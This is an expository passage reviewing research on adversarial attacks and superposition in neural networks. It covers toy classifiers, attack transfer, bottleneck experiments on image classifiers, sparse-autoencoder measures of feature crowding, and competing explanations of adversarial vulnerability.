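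An attack on one network can strengthen the correct answer in another network with a different arrangement. If a second network also used a pentagon, but with classes 3 and 5 swapped, the change in the table would raise the lead of class 1, the correct class, over class 2 from 0.69 to 1.

Whether two networks arrive at the same arrangement depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues compared three conditions:

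- Uncorrelated inputs were active independently of one another, so many different arrangements worked equally well. Attacks transferred 5% of the time.
- Paired inputs tended to be active together with a partner from another class, which restricted where the partners could go. Attacks transferred 33% of the time.
- With global correlations, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together and distant classes rarely were. Attacks transferred 98% of the time.

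As described earlier, stronger input correlations made the patterns of overlap more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* reports that transfer rates also rose with correlation for seven classes in two dimensions, from 18% to 32% to 94%.

These experiments support the explanation because the formula shows why a shared arrangement should produce shared attacks. They do not rule out other causes of transfer. Changing the correlations also changes which classes compete on a typical input, and this could itself lead two networks to share weaknesses.

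### An independent replication

In 2026 another team repeated the toy experiments and confirmed all three main claims: attacks follow the calculated direction, robustness falls as superposition increases, and attacks transfer more often when networks have similar geometries. Some of the numbers differed considerably.

PGD matched the formula even more closely, with a cosine similarity of 1.00 in all three network sizes. The replicators let each search continue to the best change it could find, while the original search stopped as soon as the prediction changed. They also confirmed that attacks match the formula when the classes are perpendicular. Those attacks point in the predicted direction but don't cross a boundary, so we can learn little about superposition from agreement alone.

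The replicators also measured the cosine similarity between successful random changes and the best attack. It was 0.64 in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest. A successful change therefore has to point partly in the predicted direction, but in larger networks more of it can point in other directions.

The next table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, for changes of length up to 0.2. Each row has a different number of classes per dimension.

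| K/m | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy decreases down every column. The replicators attribute their higher figures for two dimensions to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. For five dimensions, they used a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes this attack, but the replicators found that the released code did not include it.

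The original results also seemed to show that a network with more dimensions is more robust for the same number of classes per dimension, which was true in three of the four rows. In the replication, networks with five dimensions were more robust than networks with two only at four classes per dimension. They were about equally robust at three and less robust at one and two. The effect of the number of classes per dimension therefore looks much better supported than the effect of the number of dimensions.

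These results do not completely isolate even the effect of crowding. Each column adds classes while keeping m fixed, and with more classes the second-largest sum tends to be closer to the largest, so the task gets harder as the packing gets tighter.

For paired inputs, the replicators then varied how often one class was active when its partner was, and measured the angle between the two classes' directions. The directions stayed nearly perpendicular or pointed away from each other when the network had enough dimensions, but with too few, they moved closer as the correlation increased, until each pair merged into a single direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in networks that store features.

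When a classifier merges two classes by giving them the same direction, it keeps the total of their evidence but loses which class has more. This complicates the idea that networks arrange correlated features to avoid interference. Attack success still followed the overlaps closely, and in the replicators' tests on individual pairs of classes, attacks succeeded more often where the interference was stronger.

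### Flat boundaries with the wrong tilt

Every boundary in this classifier is flat, even in input space, because the encoder and the output layer are both linear. The true boundary between two classes is also flat, since it consists of the inputs where the two classes' sums are equal. The network is vulnerable because its boundary tilts away from the true one.

In the pentagon example, the angle between the two boundaries is 58 degrees. For a tight frame of nearly perpendicular directions with one input per class, the cosine of the angle is about

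√(m/n)

where n is now also the number of classes. With 100 classes in 20 dimensions, the tilt is about 63 degrees. An input with a single active feature lies 0.71 from the true boundary with another class but only about 0.32 from the network's boundary. More crowding increases the tilt and brings the boundary closer, without bending it at all.

Tanay and Griffin also traced adversarial examples to tilted flat boundaries, but they attributed the tilt to directions in which the data barely varies. In the toy classifier, a shortage of dimensions makes some tilt unavoidable. The vectors perpendicular to the true boundaries span K − 1 dimensions, while those perpendicular to the network's boundaries span at most m, so some of the network's boundaries must be tilted if K is greater than m + 1. Both causes can act together, because training corrects a tilt only if the data contains inputs that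 reveal it, and sparse data contains few of these.

A network with perfectly smooth boundaries can therefore be highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, so finding them is not evidence that a boundary is rough. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attacker could exploit interference at each layer of a deeper network, making small errors grow from layer to layer. Their toy models cannot be used to test this because they have only one layer of packed features.

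### Vulnerability without overlap

A network can be fragile without superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* gives the example of a network trained on modular addition, the task that led one of Prieto and colleagues' networks to arrange numbers in circles. The network receives each number as a list with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. It also uses sines and cosines, at a few frequencies, and represents these features along perpendicular directions.

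Small changes spread over one of the lists still produced wrong answers. The successful changes were waves at the frequencies the network used, and they upset the precise sine and cosine values that its later steps rely on. The researchers used this finding to build attacks without gradient search. For one sum, such an attack needed a change of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies.

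The altered lists are not valid inputs. Each represents a number mixed with traces of many others, so the right answer is less clear than in the task with sums. The example still shows that perpendicular features can be easy to disturb if later steps need exact values. Training with a method that guarantees robustness to small changes raised accuracy from 0% to 85% when each entry could change by up to 0.005. Larger attacks still succeeded, using the same frequencies.

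## Evidence from image classifiers and from adversarial training

In the toy classifiers, every input number was evidence for one known class, so researchers could calculate which numbers an attack should change. In an image classifier, pixels don't belong to classes, and the encoder between the pixels and the output layer is non-linear. The class vectors are still available, however, so Stevinson and colleagues used them to test whether overlaps shape attacks on photographs.

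### Which other scores an attack moves

They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (10 classes of larger photographs) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Most of the networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, too few for a vision transformer of this size, so they used a ResNet-50 for it. They inserted a bottleneck before the output layer. This linear layer reduces the activations to m numbers, where m is between 0.2 and 1 times the number of classes (2 to 10 for CIFAR-10).

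Suppose an attack turns a truck (the source class, s) into a car (the target class, t). If class vectors overlap, the attack should also move the scores of classes that have nothing to do with the change. The predicted movement for class c is

w_c · (w_t − w_s)

which depends only on the output layer's weights. The measured movement is the dot product of the pixel change δ with the gradient of z_c, the direction in pixel space that raises that score fastest. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two across classes. They left out the source and target, which any successful attack moves in the expected directions. In one example, the attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

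The table gives the average correlation for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Tight bottlenecks also lowered the vision transformers' accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. Attacks on a poor classifier might look different for reasons unrelated to overlap, so Stevinson and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50, which still reached 94.5% with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten. Its correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83% at every width while the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15, so lost accuracy doesn't explain the trend.

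### How much of the correlation is built in

Some of this agreement follows from calculus. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the class vectors, and J the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at the image. To first order, a pixel change δ moves the scores by WJδ. The change of a given length that closes the gap between s and t fastest is parallel to Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), so it moves the scores in proportion to

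W J Jᵀ (w_t − w_s)

The prediction is W(w_t − w_s), and the two differ only by the matrix JJᵀ between W and (w_t − w_s). If the encoder is equally sensitive in every direction of the bottleneck, JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the correlation is 1.

When m is 2, the correlation stays high even if the encoder is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Suppose the class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle and, for simplicity, the correlation includes the source and target classes. The correlation is then the cosine of the angle between w_t − w_s and JJᵀ(w_t − w_s). That angle is less than 90 degrees if the attack has any effect, so the correlation is positive. If the encoder is twice as sensitive in one direction of the plane as in the perpendicular one, the correlation is at least 0.8. These formulas only approximate the real attacks, which limit each pixel separately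 and take many steps, but a value near 0.89 is not surprising.

The decline at wider bottlenecks is also expected. When class vectors are nearly perpendicular, w_c · (w_t − w_s) is close to zero for every uninvolved class, so there is little pattern to predict, and small irregularities in JJᵀ can hide it.

The experiment shows that real encoders are uniform enough for the output layer's geometry to remain visible in the pixel gradients, which was not guaranteed in a network with twelve non-linear layers. However, the test measures side effects of the attack. A photograph is classified as "car" when its "car" score exceeds its "truck" score, and lowering its "horse" score does not contribute to that. In the toy classifier, by contrast, the attacker's changes to the evidence for uninvolved classes helped close the gap between the two competing scores.

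### Do tighter bottlenecks make attacks easier?

If overlap between class vectors caused most of the vulnerability, attacks should succeed more often at tight bottlenecks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this for vision transformers on CIFAR-10, using the same small attacks. They also tested images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. In the table, overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class vectors.

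| Dimensions | Overlap | Accuracy on clean images | On corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue against the alternative explanation that a tight bottleneck simply makes a network weaker and fragile in every way. Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with accuracy on clean ones, while accuracy under attack hardly changes, so the two kinds of fragility seem to have different causes.

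The same figures are hard to explain if superposition in the output layer makes networks vulnerable to attack. Overlap fell by a factor of five, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack at two dimensions and about 15% at ten, so by this measure the most crowded network was slightly more robust. The attack might be strong enough to hide differences, since it causes errors on most of these images at every width, and smaller attacks would be more informative. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the toy classifier, where crowding greatly reduced robust accuracy.

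Most of the widest network's vulnerability must therefore come from something other than crowded class vectors. The cause could be interference between inner features, which the bottleneck does not affect, or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Weight decay instead of a bottleneck

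Networks can also confine their activations to a few dimensions when many are available. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 384 dimensions, no bottleneck and increasing levels of weight decay. They estimated the number of dimensions in use by counting the principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them) needed to cover 95% of the variance. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured score movements rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

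They conclude that ordinary regularisation may create adversarial vulnerabilities by accident. The correlation alone can't establish this, because it describes the pattern of an attack and not how large the attack has to be. A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the rise in correlation either. The correlation was already 0.68 at nine dimensions, but ten class vectors fit into nine dimensions as a regular simplex, where every overlap is equal and the scores of uninvolved classes are therefore predicted not to move. Weight decay must have made the arrangement less regular than it needed to be, made the encoder more even, or both.

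### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Features in a network's inner layers have no labelled rows of weights, so Gorton and Lewis studied them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used four networks, described as ResNet-18s, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One had standard training, and three had adversarial training, each against larger attacks than the one before. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of each network's four main stages. When limited to 8, 16 or 32 features per input, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

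Gorton and Lewis interpret the SAE's lower error as a sign that adversarial training reduces superposition. They argue that a layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and that more of them are active at once. The SAE also confuses features more often when their directions are close together. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change in the network that would lower the error.

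In a second test they counted how many SAE features each image activated. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, as they expected if attacks work by slightly raising many overlapping features. Under FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, the average was only 128. In the first layer, FGSM activated more features than PGD. The average there was 36 for clean images, 40 under PGD and 46 under FGSM.

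Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD, as the stronger attack, exploits interference that has built up over the layers. Another explanation is that PGD pushes activations far outside the range the SAE was trained on, and an SAE may activate many features on any unusual input. Comparing successful PGD and FGSM attacks that raise the loss by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

SAE features seem to capture what makes an attack work. In a preliminary experiment with a CLIP image encoder, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The network then classified at most 11% of successfully attacked images correctly, so the reconstruction preserved most of the attack's effect. This doesn't show that the attack changed the features through interference.

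### Does reconstruction error measure superposition?

An SAE's error can also be lower because the activations it reconstructs are concentrated in fewer dimensions. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit et al., 2022) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It ranked the principal components of each layer's activations by variance and measured how quickly the variance fell. The variance fell slightly faster in the adversarially trained networks, so their activations were concentrated in somewhat fewer dimensions.

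Activations like these are easier to compress whether or not features overlap. An exaggerated example has 100 perpendicular features, which do not interfere, and a code that keeps only the eight strongest directions. If all the features have equal variance, the code misses 92% of the total variance. If the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i, it misses only 48%. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training the SAEs, but rescaling does not remove correlations between channels, so it may not remove this difference in compressibility.

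Fewer dimensions could even mean more superposition. In the weight-decay experiment, Stevinson and colleagues treated a drop in the number of dimensions in use as a source of crowding. If a robust network kept all its features but represented them in fewer dimensions, the features would have to overlap more, yet the SAE's error might still fall.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training the language model GPT-2 small on a billion tokens, with and without attacks on the input token embeddings. SAE error was 2.65% lower in the most robust version than in the standard one. Across seven versions, the variance of the activations also tended to fall off faster as robustness increased. Elimadi takes this faster fall-off as confirmation that the lower SAE error is not an artefact of SAE training. It supports the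 view that the representation became simpler, but we would also expect it if SAE error mainly reflects how quickly the variance falls off. In that case, neither measurement is specific to superposition.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAEs differently. Instead of measuring what an SAE misses, they measure how widely its activity is spread over its features. Add up the activations of SAE feature i over many inputs, and divide by the total for all features. The result, p_i, is that feature's share of the activity. The number of effective features is

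F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is largest when all shares are equal. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Rare and weak features count for less than common ones. Superposition is the ratio F/m, the number of effective features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues consider a layer to be in superposition when this ratio exceeds 1.

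To check the measure, they trained 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features in five dimensions. F calculated from an SAE correlated at 0.94 with F calculated directly from the toy model's weights. In another test, F leveled off as they enlarged the SAE if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE split single features into several.

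F measures the variety of features in use, but not the angles between them, because its formula doesn't use the feature directions. Bereska and colleagues therefore go too far in describing F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. In the example with unequal shares, F is only 2.6, but the four features need four dimensions to be perpendicular. Stored in three dimensions, they would have to overlap, yet F/m would be 0.85. Splitting can instead make F too high. If an SAE represented every feature as two equally active halves, F would double with no change in the network.

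### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes, network width and the strength of the attacks used in training.

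Adversarial training increased the number of effective features, F, in two-class tasks, sometimes doubling it, but generally lowered it in ten-class tasks, by up to 60% in some layers. The reductions were larger on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two small datasets, than on MNIST. Greater width had the opposite effect to greater difficulty. Networks with only eight hidden units or filters lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them, even with ten classes.

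When the task is hard for the size of the network, robust training forces the network to discard features, a case Bereska and colleagues call scarcity. When the network has spare capacity, which they call abundance, it can add features that help it resist attacks.

In ResNet-18, F fell by up to 50% in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle and rose up to fourfold in the last layers. At a quarter of the usual width, F no longer rose in the last layers and fell less in the early ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that attacks can easily exploit early layers because these respond to fine details of the image, while later layers represent more meaningful properties and can safely add more of them.

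Several results don't fit the two cases neatly. Moderate adversarial training sometimes raised F, and stronger training then lowered it below its starting value. Networks with two classes occasionally had fewer effective features than those with three. Bereska and colleagues warn that F depends on the quality and settings of the SAE, so it is useful for comparing networks measured in the same way but not as a literal count. They observed that adversarial training changed F, but this does not establish that F affects robustness.

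The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 may also cover a narrower range of attack strengths than the nominal limits suggest. Those limits went up to 0.3, but according to the listed settings, the training attacks took ten steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel value by at most 0.078 in total.

### How both SAE studies could be right

In the last layers of ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis infer less superposition after adversarial training, while Bereska and colleagues find more. The two studies seem to disagree most here, but they measured different things. Gorton and Lewis asked how well a few active features can describe one input, whereas F depends on how many features share the activity over a whole dataset.

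Suppose an ordinary layer uses 100 features equally often, with ten active on each image, and a robust layer uses 200 features equally often, with five active on each image. F would double from 100 to 200. An SAE limited to eight active features could describe the robust layer perfectly, but would have to leave out at least two features per image in the ordinary layer. A robust layer can therefore have both a higher F and a lower SAE reconstruction error.

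This example also shows why neither number is enough to determine how vulnerable a layer is. With random directions, typical interference on ordinary inputs depends on the number of active features, so it would be about 30% lower in the robust layer. But if an attacker could change every feature separately, the largest possible shift in a reading would be about 40% higher in that layer, because the shift grows with √(n/m) and the layer has more features to exploit.

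The tasks also differed. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same architecture could face scarcity on ImageNet and abundance on CIFAR-10. If so, F should fall in the last layers of the robust ImageNet networks. Calculating both F and the reconstruction error on the same networks would show whether the difference comes from the measures or the tasks.

### Which features adversarial training removes

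Toy models let researchers see what happens to each feature, and so check whether ‖W‖²/m is lower after adversarial training only because the feature vectors are shorter. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment and counted a feature as dropped if its vector was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, so shorter vectors were not the whole explanation. Elimadi chose these levels because the difference was consistent there. When features were active less than about 2% of the time, both kinds of network kept every feature.

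Elimadi then made 30 of the features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing features that attacks can easily alter, so the network has fewer features to represent.

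The experiment makes this outcome likely. Attacks could be up to 10% as long as the average input, and the strong features dominate that average. With features active 10% of the time, the limit is roughly five times the value of an active weak feature, so an attacker could easily erase or imitate one. Keeping such a feature would bring little benefit and considerable risk. The result clearly shows how scarcity could work, but it doesn't show that the features an image classifier drops are weak in this sense. These toy networks also only reconstruct their inputs, so a feature can't help to predict a class.

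### Two accounts that do not need superposition

Elimadi's division into strong and weak features comes from one of two well-known explanations of adversarial examples that make no reference to overlap.

The older one is about linearity. According to *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d pixel values. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the score rises by

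ε (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|)

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and weights of size 0.01, changes of 2/255 move the score by 0.24 if each change has the same sign as its weight. The same changes with random signs would typically move the score by about 0.004. Many changes that are each too small to notice add up when their signs match the weights, and the calculation does not depend on how the network packs its features.

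Linearity explains why a network responds strongly to a coordinated change, but not why the response is wrong. The linear toy classifier, for example, had no adversarial examples when each class had its own dimension. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if its boundary also points in the wrong direction. Superposition can cause this, as can the boundary tilting described earlier.

The second account is about the data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that a small change can erase or reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not stop it from using these features, even if people can't see them. On this view, an attacked image contains real evidence for the wrong class, and the network has used it correctly.

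The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment with wrong labels. The researchers altered images with attacks towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. Every label looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary images correctly. This suggests that the attacks had added patterns that really belong to the target classes. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could also explain the result, because an attack is a combination of features that are useful on clean images.

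Suppose an attacker targets the pentagon classifier from the previous section, starting from each of the five classes equally often and always aiming at class 2. Starting from class s, the attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's vector and w_2 − w_s. The five class vectors add up to zero, so averaging over the starting classes leaves only the overlaps with w_2. On average, the attack raises the evidence for class 2 by 1 unit and for its neighbours, classes 1 and 3, by 0.309, and lowers the evidence for classes 4 and 5 by 0.809. A new classifier that learned these averages for every target class would have the same scores as the original and would correctly classify any clean input with one active feature, so success on clean images doesn't rule out interference.

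### Observations that would separate the accounts

All three mechanisms can operate in the same network, and they are not entirely independent. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for a decision, and fragile if it overlaps them. But the three accounts imply different results when researchers change one factor at a time.

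| Experiment | Accumulated linear effects | Fragile patterns | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the features more dimensions, with the same data | Little change | Little change | Attacks must be larger |
| Remove fragile but predictive patterns from the data | Little change | Attacks must be much larger | Attacks must be larger only if the features become less crowded |
| Find the features through which an attack works | Many small contributions, whatever the features mean | Features that predict the source or target class | Features that are irrelevant to both classes but overlap their directions |

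The bottleneck experiment on CIFAR-10 was a version of the first test, limited to class vectors. Accuracy under attack barely changed, which is evidence against overlap in the output layer as the main cause and is compatible with the other two accounts. Nobody has yet run the experiment cleanly for inner features. Widening a layer adds parameters and may also lead the network to learn more features, so the crowding might not decrease.

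Adversarial training doesn't clearly distinguish between the accounts either. If it removes fragile features and so reduces crowding, as in Elimadi's toy model, the network could become more robust because the fragile features are gone, because the remaining ones interfere less, or both. One test would be to remove the same features from an ordinary network and narrow the layer to restore the original crowding. If that network became as robust as the adversarially trained one, the reduced interference would have contributed little. The increases in F that Bereska and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the superposition account, though they would fit if the added features were robust and seldom active together.

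Another test is whether attacks transfer between networks. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the patterns of class-vector overlap were similar, which could help attacks to transfer. But when they fine-tuned a network pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy was close to 100% and the class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class should often fail to transfer between such networks if transfer depends on the order of the class vectors, but should still succeed if it depends on fragile patterns in the images. The networks would need separately trained encoders, since two copies of one encoder would share weaknesses simply because they are copies.
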